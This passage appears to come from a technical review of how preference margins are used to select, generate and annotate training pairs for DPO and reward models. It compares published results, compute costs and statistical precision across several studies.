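Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with Huang and colleagues' alignment potential and with RS-DPO. RS-DPO samples several new responses from the target model, scores them with a reward model and builds pairs from them, so it changes the data as well as how pairs are selected. The numbers are win rates against the model before preference training.

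| Model and test | Alignment potential | RS-DPO | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback test prompts | 79.99 | 75.98 | 83.97 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval | 80.88 | 84.84 | 87.08 |
| Llama, Vicuna-Bench | 74.69 | 82.81 | 86.88 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 85.30 | 82.05 | 88.40 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback test prompts | 67.84 | 64.87 | 67.32 |
| Qwen, AlpacaEval | 71.11 | 74.07 | 71.52 |
| Qwen, Vicuna-Bench | 66.87 | 71.90 | 67.19 |
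| Qwen, Arena-Hard | 66.55 | 61.32 | 68.63 |

LossDiff-IRM won every comparison on Llama but only one of four on Qwen. On Qwen, RS-DPO was ahead on AlpacaEval and Vicuna-Bench, and alignment potential was marginally ahead on the UltraFeedback prompts. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so its rankings are unreliable. Alignment potential and LossDiff-IRM are too close to separate on Qwen on any benchmark except perhaps Arena-Hard.

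The result is more useful as a partial replication of Huang and colleagues, and it adds the comparison with the full dataset that their study lacked. Selecting pairs by alignment potential beat training on all pairs in all eight comparisons, under a different preference loss and on UltraFeedback's original responses. Evidently, two rules that treat margins quite differently can both improve on the full dataset.

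### Is quality a property of the model?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the influence estimates that a pair's quality depends on the model being trained. The pairs they selected for different Pythia models overlapped more than those they selected for models from different families. Filtering by GPT-4's scores raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate but not Qwen's.

Other evidence suggests that models largely agree on how to rank pairs. In the learned-step experiment in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, different model families learned pairs in a similar order. The researchers also used a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking to train a 7-billion-parameter model, and it helped only slightly less than the larger model's own ranking. Qi and colleagues also found no benefit from matching the model that selects pairs to the model being trained.

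Both findings could be true. A wrong label is wrong for every model, but a correct translation from Japanese may help only some models. Training Llama on the pairs selected for Qwen, and Qwen on those selected for Llama, would directly test the stronger claim that a pair that helps one model can harm another.

### Noise, capacity or selector

Noise is the best-supported reason to avoid strongly negative margins. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, difficult pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, than in the cleaner Argilla collection. But noise can't be the only cause, because Wibisono and colleagues found that easier pairs worked better even with a perfect reward model, especially for smaller base models, as the capacity explanation predicts.

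Which model selects the pairs seems to matter less than how it was trained. Replacing one aligned selector with another changed the accuracy of Qi and colleagues' reward models by about a point, but training the selector for a few more passes over the same pairs almost erased the relation between margin and influence. This could explain why Deng and colleagues benefit from the pairs with the highest margins while Zhang and colleagues remove them.

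None of the three explanations accounts well for the success of the lowest-margin 10% of pairs in Qi and colleagues' DPO experiments. Those pairs beat random pairs by about one point, so their success may need less explaining than the losses of 20 points or more that Deng and colleagues saw with negative margins.

To separate the three, researchers could first have experts label several thousand UltraFeedback pairs, recording errors separately from differences in taste. They would then divide the pairs into equal groups by signed margin, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They would train a small and a large target on each group for the same number of steps, once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones. Both targets must use the same ranking, which the Qwen2.5 experiment did not ensure. Finally, they would repeat everything with a second selector and several random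 seeds.

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Noise | Correcting the labels removes most of the damage from low-margin pairs, for both targets |
| Capacity | With correct labels, low-margin pairs still harm the small target but help the large one |
| Selector | With the same labels and target, the best group changes when the selector changes |

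## How are margins used when pairs are generated or sent for annotation?

The selection rules so far apply to finished pairs, which already have two responses and a label. Developers who create their own preference data can also use margins earlier, to choose which of a model's sampled responses to pair and which unlabeled pairs are worth paying annotators to label. At this stage, they can still replace a bad pair with a better one for the same prompt, whereas a filter can only discard it.

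### Pairing the best response with the worst

The usual way to build on-policy pairs is to sample several responses to each prompt, often five, and score them with a reward model. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. This gives every prompt the largest explicit margin its samples allow, but it also produces a pair when all the responses are almost equally good.

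RS-DPO (2024) pairs sampled responses only if their reward gap exceeds a threshold. If four responses score 9, 7, 4 and 3, a threshold of 3.5 allows three pairs: 9 against 3, 9 against 4, and 7 against 3. Best-against-worst pairing would make only the first. If the scores are 6.0, 5.8, 5.5 and 5.1, the same threshold allows no pairs. A threshold therefore favors prompts where the model's answers vary widely in quality.

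In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that pairing the best response with the worst eventually gives worse results as the number of samples per prompt grows, even though the best response improves and the margin gets larger. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with ArmoRM and trained with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The gaps in the table are the averages expected from normally distributed scores.

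| Samples per prompt | Gap between best and worst, in standard deviations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 42.0% |

To find a better rule, the researchers sampled 200 responses to each prompt and picked seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score (μ) and to one and two standard deviations (σ) above and below it. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four models on each.

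On Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing the response at μ + 2σ with the one at μ − 2σ gave a win rate of 48.18%. That is about 3 points higher than pairing the best of five samples with the worst, and 5 points higher than doing the same with 200 samples. Small gaps did much worse, with a win rate of 34.63% for pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ.

The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 400 samples per prompt.

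| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

When the chosen response has the highest score, any rejected response scoring between the mean and μ − 2σ works about equally well, although Xiao and colleagues emphasize μ − 2σ. Avoiding the lowest-scoring response seems to matter more than matching an exact score.

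### Why the lowest score is a bad choice

Xiao and colleagues explain the decline through the growth of the margin. For normally distributed scores and a large number of samples $n$, the expected gap between the best and the worst is roughly

$$r_{\max} - r_{\min} \approx 2\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

If this gap is put into the logistic loss, the loss is nearly flat, so the policy learns little more from the pair and overfits to outliers. But DPO's loss depends on the implicit margin, not the explicit one, so it can flatten only after the policy has learned to separate the two responses. The training curves fit this corrected argument, since best-against-worst pairs reached the lowest loss of the six datasets compared.

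Reward model errors are another possible cause, since they exaggerate the most extreme scores, and more so with 200 samples than with five. However, these errors should make the highest-scoring response as misleading as the lowest-scoring one, and using the highest-scoring response did little or no harm.

The problem therefore seems to come from the lowest-scoring responses. The worst of several hundred responses may have an obvious defect, such as being empty or in the wrong language. The policy almost never writes such a response, so learning to avoid it would hardly change its ordinary answers. Reading a sample of the lowest-scoring responses would show whether this is the reason.

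The choice of β may also have contributed. Xiao and colleagues set it to 0.01 for three of their four models. At that value, Deng and colleagues sometimes got chaotic text from large-margin pairs. The fourth model, Mistral Instruct, had a β of 0.1, and its win rate rose slightly with more samples before falling.

Xiao and colleagues recommend picking the chosen response from all $n$ samples and using the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe this lowest score as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although with normally distributed scores it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Judging by the table, this gap hardly matters. With this rule, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama Instruct after 100.

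The extra sampling brings only a modest gain over a well-tuned standard method. With 400 samples per prompt, pairing the highest-scoring response with one scoring two standard deviations below the mean beat the researchers' own result from pairing the best with the worst by 7 points. It beat the SimPO paper's five-sample DPO result by only 0.9 points, while using 80 times as many samples.

### Selecting pairs in every round

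In iterative DPO, developers sample responses from the latest policy, build and label new pairs, train on them, and repeat. Even pairs with the largest available reward gap can be ambiguous under a second reward model, so Deng and colleagues added their BeeS filter to this loop to keep pairs with large explicit and implicit margins. In each of three rounds, they used 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts and kept 5,000 pairs. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

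| Model and round | All pairs, length-controlled | BeeS, length-controlled | All pairs, raw | BeeS, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base, 1 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 13.4 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 8B base, 2 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3 8B base, 3 | 29.0 | 32.3 | 30.9 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 1 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 2 | 42.5 | 46.4 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 3 | 44.5 | 48.5 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

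The paper's introduction swaps the table's two final win rates for the Instruct model, giving 54.99% as the length-controlled rate. The table is more likely to be right, because the raw win rate is higher than the length-controlled rate in every other row for that model.

After three rounds, BeeS was ahead by 3 to 4 points with length control and by 2 to 3 without it. The base model was slightly behind after the first round, so its advantage came from the later rounds. BeeS saves training time but not generation time, since the policy still has to answer all 20,000 prompts before the filter can compare the pairs. The comparison also didn't include a random sample of 5,000 pairs per round, so some of the gain could come from training for fewer steps.

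### Selecting pairs from newly written prompts

A model can generate prompts as well as responses. In the eva ("evolving alignment") framework, developers select the prompts whose pairs have the largest explicit margins. The model then rewrites those prompts into new ones and answers them, and a reward model labels the answers. Huang and colleagues replaced the explicit margin with their alignment potential score, which favors pairs with a large explicit margin and a small implicit one. They also had the model write the new prompts before any selection, then used the score to select from the finished pairs.

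In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B were trained on 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback pairs plus 10,000 more, which were either also ordinary pairs or the new pairs ranked highest by one of the two scores. The numbers are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and loss | Ordinary pairs | New pairs, explicit margin | New pairs, alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
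| Llama, DPO | 42.7 | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama, SimPO | 35.8 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| Gemma, DPO | 62.6 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 66.4 | 66.8 | 66.9 |

The last two columns differ only in the choice of score, because both scores select from newly written prompts. Selecting by alignment potential gave results nearly 3 points higher on Llama and less than 1 point higher on Gemma. It substantially outperformed ordinary pairs only for Llama with SimPO. In the other cases, a developer with 10,000 unused prompts would have done about as well by using those.

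Huang and colleagues also scaled the method up with Gemma and SimPO. They started from 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, had the model write more prompts, and selected the best 30,000 pairs from the combined pool. Training on these pairs beat training on the full set of about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs by 2.3 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 points on Arena-Hard. But the two datasets contain different prompts, so the gain may come partly from the new prompts. A comparison with 30,000 random pairs from the same pool would have shown how much the selection contributed.

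### Margins without labels

Before annotation, neither response is the chosen one, so a pair has no signed margin. A scorer can still estimate which response is better and by how much. The absolute margin measures how strongly the scorer favors its own guess, and developers can use it in two opposite ways:

- Uncertainty sampling sends annotators the pairs with small margins, where the model can't predict the label.
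- Confidence sampling sends them the pairs with large margins, where the label will usually confirm the model's guess but will occasionally correct a serious mistake.

DPO's gradient weight shows what each can achieve. Suppose the policy's margins are calibrated, so that its guess is right with probability σ(|Δ|).

| Absolute margin | Chance that the guess is right | Weight if right | Weight if wrong | Average weight |
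|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Confident mistakes produce the largest updates but are rare. Even if the policy is overconfident, the average weight at a large margin exceeds 0.5 only when the policy mispredicts the preferred response more than half the time. Confidence sampling therefore needs another advantage, such as more reliable labels or pairs whose responses differ more in content.

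William Muldrew and colleagues proposed a form of confidence sampling in 2024. According to *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the method assumes that training starts from a base model with very few labels, where large margins produce larger gradients. Yang and colleagues studied a later stage, after a Llama 3 8B model had learned from 10,000 preference pairs, and found that small margins worked better.

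Their procedure had four steps:

1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, which gives 28 possible pairs per prompt.
2. The policy and its reference policy give every pair an implicit margin.
3. The researchers select pairs with the smallest margins, the largest margins, or at random. They do this either among the 28 pairs for one prompt or across all prompts.
4. PairRM, a reward model that stands in for human annotators, labels the selected pairs, and the policy trains on them.

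On AlpacaEval 2, selecting the pairs with the smallest margins beat random selection, and selecting those with the largest margins did worst, whether pairs were selected within prompts or across them. For selection within prompts, PairRM agreed with the policy's guess on 55% of the smallest-margin pairs and 63% of the largest-margin pairs. The policy was thus wrong about more than a third of the pairs it was most confident about, but correcting those mistakes still helped less than labeling the pairs it was uncertain about.

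Choosing pairs with small margins kept its advantage over three rounds of 5,000 labels each. Random selection helped for the first one or two rounds, but then the win rate fell. Yang and colleagues also recommend spending more of the budget in early rounds, but the evidence is weak. With GPT-4 as the judge, decreasing, constant and increasing budgets gave win rates of 13.5%, 13.1% and 12.1%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points.

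This approach might work less well with human annotators. A reward model gives a pair the same label every time, even if the responses are nearly equal, while people are less consistent about slight preferences. Close pairs can also take people longer to judge, but Yang and colleagues count every label as equally expensive. Both problems would be smaller if the policy is uncertain about pairs that people find easy. Many pairs could be like this, since explicit and implicit margins correlate only weakly.

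### Active selection since 2025

Active learning means choosing which examples to label. Branislav Kveton and colleagues adapted it to DPO in 2025, for both existing datasets and pairs collected during training. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) applies it to reward models and argues for labeling near-ties, because the most ambiguous pairs are informative. Its guarantee on the number of labels needed depends on how difficult the particular problem is, while guarantees for earlier methods mainly covered the worst case.

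*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of confidence sampling based on Muldrew's. This method first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins. The table shows results for harmlessness training with two of the models that supplied labels. Win rates are against the policy before DPO, averaged over three random seeds, and the labeling model is also the judge.

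| Labels from | Policy | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork | Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |

Random selection did better than the method in five of the six cases. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' result for large margins, but the method also selects prompts, so the margins may not be the only reason it did badly. Its entropy estimate sums over tokens, which favors prompts with long answers. Oh and colleagues did not test small margins.

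Active selection did protect against some training failures. With labels from Beaver, a safety reward model, Gemma's average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under random selection and stayed almost unchanged under active selection. The drop under random selection came from severe failures with some seeds, not a steady decline. In one Gemma run with Beaver, all 16 sampled answers were eventually empty, yet the policy's win rate under Beaver was still above 70%. A high win rate from the model that supplied the labels is therefore poor evidence that the selected pairs were good.

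Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random selection. If people label the pairs, a few minutes of computing may be short compared with the time they spend labeling. With automatic labels, only a clear gain would justify the delay, and the active method showed no such gain here.

### Looking for large quality gaps

Large explicit margins have done better than large implicit ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models answer each UltraFeedback prompt. A group of small reward networks predicted the quality of each answer, and the spread of their predictions measured the uncertainty. A selection rule then picked two answers per prompt, a language model judged which was better, and the reward networks were trained on the new labels before the next batch.

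The researchers introduced two rules for choosing pairs with large gaps. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, given the uncertainty in the predictions. Suppose the predictions for three answers are 5 ± 1, 2 ± 0.5 and 3 ± 3. The largest predicted gap is between the first two answers, but DeltaUCB pairs the first with the third, because their scores could be as far apart as 6 and 0. DRTS draws random scores from the range of plausible values, then picks one answer with the highest drawn score and one with the lowest.

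The table shows how much each rule improved an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The policy column gives the average across four benchmarks after DPO, and the reward-model column gives accuracy on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise.

| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
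| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best against worst | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two probable best answers (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Both new rules matched or beat best-against-worst pairing with a fifteenth of the judgments. The poor result for DTS shows that good chosen responses aren't enough. DTS pairs strong answers with other strong answers, and the policy learned less from these pairs than from random ones.

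Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset. These methods reduce only the number of labels needed, since thirty models still had to answer every prompt. In this experiment, the researchers also computed all the judge's scores in advance.

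Best-against-worst pairing did well here with 30 answers, but in Xiao and colleagues' experiments it did worse as the number of samples grew. The source of the answers may explain the difference. The worst of 400 samples from one policy is a rare failure, while the worst answer from 30 different models may be typical of a weak model.

The results also don't contradict Yang and colleagues' preference for small margins. They selected pairs that the policy's likelihoods couldn't separate, while Melikidze and colleagues selected pairs that probably differed in quality. A pair can meet both conditions, and alignment potential would rank it highly.

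It is less clear how much the labels contribute when the quality gap is large. The method in the last row of the table needs no annotation, because it assumes that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model writes better answers than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. It gave the best policy under DPO, but did much worse for reward models and for policies trained with IPO or SimPO. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of answers from only two models. Training on the pairs that DRTS selects, with the reward networks' predictions as labels, would show whether the judge is needed for these pairs.

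## When does margin filtering save data, and what can it lose?

"Data-efficient" can mean three things for a margin filter, and each needs its own comparison. It can mean that the selected pairs train a better model than a random sample of the same size, that they train one as good as the full dataset does, or that they make the model cheaper to produce, even with the cost of selection included.

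| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Better than random pairs | Random subsets of equal size, the same number of training steps, several seeds |
| As good as the full dataset | A full-data run with its own best settings, and a test that can detect a small loss |
| Cheaper overall | A count of all computing, including the scoring and any training of the selector |

Deng et al., Qi et al. and Zhang et al. all filter pairs that are already labeled, so their methods can save computation at most, not annotation. Zhang et al. set aside a fifth of the pairs for validation and keep 64% of the rest for their 8-billion-parameter models. The final models train on about half of UltraFeedback, but the method uses all of its labels.

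### How much of the data to keep

Qi and colleagues trained reward models on different shares of SHP, taking the pairs with the lowest signed implicit margins first. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Share kept | Pairs | Total | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19,000 | 62.8 | 58.7 | 61.8 | 54.6 |
| 10% | 39,000 | 70.6 | 63.4 | 80.6 | 55.3 |
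| 15% | 58,000 | 71.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.0 |
| 20% | 77,000 | 70.8 | 63.7 | 80.3 | 55.8 |
| 30% | 116,000 | 69.8 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 56.1 |
| 50% | 193,000 | 69.9 | 61.8 | 79.5 | 56.7 |
| 100% | 385,000 | 70.1 | 60.4 | 79.1 | 56.2 |

The paper recommends keeping 10–15% of SHP. But when 10% or more is kept, the RewardBench totals differ by only 1.3 points, and with about 3,000 test pairs, each total has a standard error of nearly 1 point. The results show that a tenth of SHP works about as well as all of it, but they don't show that 15% is better than 30%. A random tenth also reached 68.8%, so any sample of that size gives most of the benefit of SHP.

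The drop at 5% is real, but probably isn't caused by having too few pairs. The lowest 5% of SHP still contains three times as many pairs as the lowest 10% of UltraFeedback, on which the same kind of reward model reached a total of 73.3%. The lowest-margin pairs are those whose labels most strongly contradict the selector's scores, so the smallest subset may have the highest proportion of wrong labels. Training on a random 5% of SHP would test this explanation.

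Rules that keep the highest margins have the opposite problem. The BeeS method of Deng and colleagues starts with the labels that both scorers support most strongly, so each pair added after that is less certain. When Zhang and colleagues cut 0 to 30% from each end of their two rankings, performance roughly rose and then fell, as stricter thresholds began to remove useful pairs. The best share therefore depends on the ranking rule as well as the dataset, so a developer can't apply the 10–15% from one method to another.

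### Why β changes the answer

With a lower β, DPO keeps learning from a pair for longer. At β = 0.1, a pair's gradient weight falls to 0.1 when the log-ratio gap reaches 22, but at β = 0.01 the gap must reach 220. A small dataset therefore provides useful gradients for longer.

The same change makes the first gradients ten times smaller, but Adam-family optimizers, the standard choice for language models, cancel most of this effect by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients. With these optimizers, lowering β mainly lets training push the responses in the same pairs further apart.

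Deng and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B Instruct and responses sampled from that model. With β lowered to 0.01, 3,000 pairs selected by BeeS gave about the same win rate on AlpacaEval 2 as the full set of 60,000. This is their most striking claim of data efficiency, but it depends on how they trained the full-data model, and they don't make clear which β they used for it. If it was 0.1, the comparison changed the loss as well as the data. If it was 0.01, the full-data model trained for twenty times as many steps with only a weak penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and may have moved too far. The same β had already damaged models they trained on 6,000 large-margin pairs. A fair comparison would tune β separately for each dataset size.

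β is also hard to compare across studies, because some versions of DPO average the log-ratios over tokens. Djuhera and colleagues used such a version with β = 5 for most of their models. For two responses of 500 tokens each, that has the same effect as β = 0.01 in ordinary DPO.

### Whether the full-data run gets a fair chance

Deng and colleagues used the same learning rate and two passes for both the selected 10% and the full dataset, but these settings may not suit both equally well. Some of BeeS's lead over the full dataset may come from taking a tenth as many steps. Evaluating checkpoints from the full-data run would show whether it had been better earlier.

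Training on a random subset partly tests whether the gains from selection come from shorter training, since it shortens training without improving the data. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Llama had a lower win rate on all four benchmarks when trained on a random 64% of the data than on the full dataset, so shorter training can't explain its gains from selection. For a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, however, a random half of the data beat the full dataset on three of the four benchmarks, by 1 to 2 points. Part of that model's gain from selection may come from shorter training.

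Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen with settings published by TuluDPO's developers, which gave TuluDPO an advantage. Their smaller mixture, UltraMix, still beat it, so a poorly tuned baseline is less likely to explain the result. However, UltraMix also draws on four datasets besides TuluDPO.

Developers can also change the loss instead of the data. In the experiment with β = 0.01, Deng and colleagues compared BeeS with SimPO, β-DPO and α-DPO, which used the full dataset. The alternative losses mainly raised the length-controlled win rate, while BeeS also raised the raw win rate. The lower β may have contributed to that advantage.

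### What the scoring costs

Scoring a pair by implicit margin takes about half as much compute as one DPO step on that pair, if the selector is the same size as the target. If one forward pass of a model over one response is one unit of compute, a backward pass is about two. The DPO step then takes about 8 units: 2 for the policy's forward passes, 4 for its backward passes and 2 for the reference policy's forward passes. Scoring the pair takes four forward passes, or 4 units.

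For a selector with $N_s$ parameters, a target with $N_t$ parameters, $k$ passes over the training data and a kept share $s$, the cost relative to training on everything is

$$\text{relative cost} = s + \frac{N_s}{2k\,N_t}$$

With equal sizes, one pass and a share of 10%, this gives 60%. Qi and colleagues measured a similar figure on Skywork, where scoring, selection and training took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset. Filtering removed nine tenths of the data but saved only a third of the time, because about 70 of the 83 minutes must have gone into scoring and selection. With equal sizes and one pass, a filter that keeps more than half of the data takes more time than it saves on the first run.

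The next table applies the same arithmetic to three methods, counting the compute for one full-data run as 100%. It assumes one training pass for Qi and colleagues' method and two for the others.

| Method | Selection | First run, with selection | Each later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 10% kept | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| Deng and colleagues, 10% kept | 23% | 33% | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 64% kept | 88% | 152% | 64% |

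BeeS needs little compute to select data because its 3-billion-parameter selector scores the data for an 8-billion-parameter target model. Deng and colleagues report that training on all of UltraFeedback takes about 9 hours on four A100 GPUs, so their procedure should take about 3 hours. The two scorers, one of which is an 8-billion-parameter reward model, take up more than half of that time.

Zhang and colleagues' method takes about one and a half times as much computing as ordinary training, because it first trains the target on all the pairs and then trains a copy on the validation set. It doesn't save computing on a single run, but it may still be worthwhile because it gave better models. The method in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* also adds computing. It trains six copies, each on half the data, which together process at least as many pairs as three full passes before the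 final training begins.

The savings grow when developers train on the same subset several times, for example to tune the learning rate. If selection costs $C$ and a full-data run costs $F$, selection has paid for itself once the number of runs exceeds

$$n = \frac{C}{(1-s)\,F}$$

For Zhang and colleagues, $n$ is 2.4, so the total savings exceed $C$ on the third run. Qi and colleagues used a selector that other developers had already aligned. If they had needed a full DPO run to produce it, $C$ would have risen to about 1.5 times $F$, and the total savings would have exceeded it on the second run.

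Published figures for savings often leave out the compute used to select the data. Djuhera and colleagues report that training Llama on UltraMix took 8 GPU hours, against 11 for TuluDPO, and saved 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. But they used a 70-billion-parameter model to rate the prompts for quality, difficulty and task. Such a model needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so processing 21 million tokens, or about 80 for each prompt in TuluDPO, uses up the saving. The rating instructions are probably longer than 80 tokens. However, Djuhera and colleagues released their ratings, so other developers can use them without repeating the computation.

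### Using one selection for several models

Selection is more worthwhile if the selected pairs work for more than one model. Deng and colleagues used their small Llama selector to choose 6,000 pairs for two models from a different family, Qwen2.5. The table shows the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Target | Full data, length-controlled | BeeS, length-controlled | Full data, raw | BeeS, raw |
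|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 | 46.2 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.2 | 46.8 | 49.7 |

The selection clearly helped the 7-billion-parameter model. For the larger one, the length-controlled rate hardly changed, and the 3-point gain in the raw rate could be due to chance. Both results support the claim that a tenth of the data can match the full dataset. They don't show how much the margins contributed, because no Qwen model was trained on a random subset for comparison.

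BeeS's success with losses other than DPO mostly carried over from the Llama 3 base model to the Instruct model. Under SLiC, Zhang and colleagues' method raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval from 72.1% to 78.8%, and Qwen's from 59.7% to 67.6%. This shows that their selection rule works with more than one loss, which is a weaker result than showing that one fixed subset works with more than one loss.

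Zhang and colleagues found less overlap between selections for different model families, but a subset selected for one model may still work well for another, because two different subsets can be equally good for a model. Even if a reused subset is slightly worse than one selected for the second model, it may be the better choice because selection doesn't have to be run again.

### How precise the measurements are

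On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, a win rate of $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/805}$, or about 1.4 points at 20%. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2 points, or somewhat less if both models do badly on the same prompts. For a true difference of 1 point to equal two standard errors, researchers would need about 13,000 prompts.

BeeS leads random pairs by 5 to 10 points, which is well above this error. Qi and colleagues' policies lead the full-data ones by an average of 0.9 length-controlled points, with a standard error of about 1 point. They report that their policies win in 88% of cases, but this is seven of eight comparisons, made up of raw and length-controlled win rates for four selected datasets. Both rates come from the same answers, so the eight comparisons are not independent.

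Showing that a subset matches the full dataset requires even more precision. At win rates around 35%, the standard error of a difference is 2.4 points, so two models with equal scores could still differ by more than 4 points in true win rate. The AlpacaEval result with 3,000 pairs therefore does not rule out a noticeable loss by itself.

Differences between training runs add to the error. Deng and colleagues justify running each experiment once by saying that such experiments are expensive and "relatively robust". Assuming robustness is risky for small subsets, because one random sample of 2,000 pairs doesn't show how much such samples vary. With human preferences from HH, a reward model trained on Qi and colleagues' selected pairs scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for one random tenth and 71.1% for the full dataset. The lead over random pairs is larger than the error from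 the test questions, but other random tenths might have scored higher.

Systematic bias is harder to remove because more prompts and seeds don't reduce it. Response length is one source of this bias. Qi and colleagues' selection from Skywork already favors long responses, and the pairs that only their method selected are longer still, with chosen responses averaging 2,314 tokens.

The gains may also arise because GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 models judge AlpacaEval 2. A filter that keeps the pairs most consistent with those scores may raise the win rate by training the policy to write responses that GPT-4 rates highly. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found large gains with a Qwen model as the judge, and Djuhera and colleagues found smaller gains on benchmarks that mostly don't use a judge.

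### Subtle distinctions and rare topics

Filtering for large margins removes pairs with small differences, even when their labels are right. In the Code-Preference-Pairs dataset, Djuhera and colleagues found many pairs with small reward differences where both programs do the same thing but the chosen one has added comments. A model trained without these pairs could still learn to write working code, but would learn less about making it readable.

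Margin filtering can remove rare topics entirely, because reward model scores vary less on unfamiliar material. Suppose a dataset has 9,500 chat pairs and 500 pairs about tax law. The margins average 1 in both groups, but their standard deviation is 3 for chat and 1 for tax law. Keeping the 1,000 pairs with the largest margins sets the threshold at about 4.8, which almost certainly removes every tax law pair. Keeping the top tenth of each topic would avoid this.

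Djuhera and colleagues saw a large shift of this kind in the first version of UltraMix. They had filtered the data by prompt quality and difficulty, whether the reward model's ranking matched the label, and the chosen response's score.

| Task | TuluDPO | First version, 170,000 pairs | Final version, 190,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 48.6% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Reasoning | 19.0% | 5.8% | 9.2% |
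| Coding | 12.7% | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Mathematics | 5.3% | 24.8% | 19.6% |

The shift may be smaller, because the same paper reports elsewhere that TuluDPO is 38% information seeking and 17% mathematics. The filter on the chosen response's score may also have contributed more to the shift than the margins did. Reward scores were higher for difficult and well-written prompts, so a minimum score removes some kinds of prompt more than others. A margin compares two responses to the same prompt, which cancels any effect the prompt has on both scores.

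To repair the balance, the researchers first added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 pairs for information seeking and reasoning, including some with prompts of only average quality. The last step raised the average benchmark score from 55.4 to 56.0 for Llama and from 61.6 to 62.1 for Qwen. The researchers credit the 3,000 pairs for this gain, but judging by the reported shares, the number of information-seeking pairs grew by about 11,000, so the datasets before and after this step must differ in other ways.

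When the reward filter was the only rule for building the mixture, the largest losses were in mathematics and coding. Llama scored 13.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 22.7% with TuluDPO, and 59.1% on the coding test HumanEval, compared with 67.2%. With the same filter applied to TuluDPO alone, the MATH score was 22.8%, which again suggests that the mix of data caused the losses.

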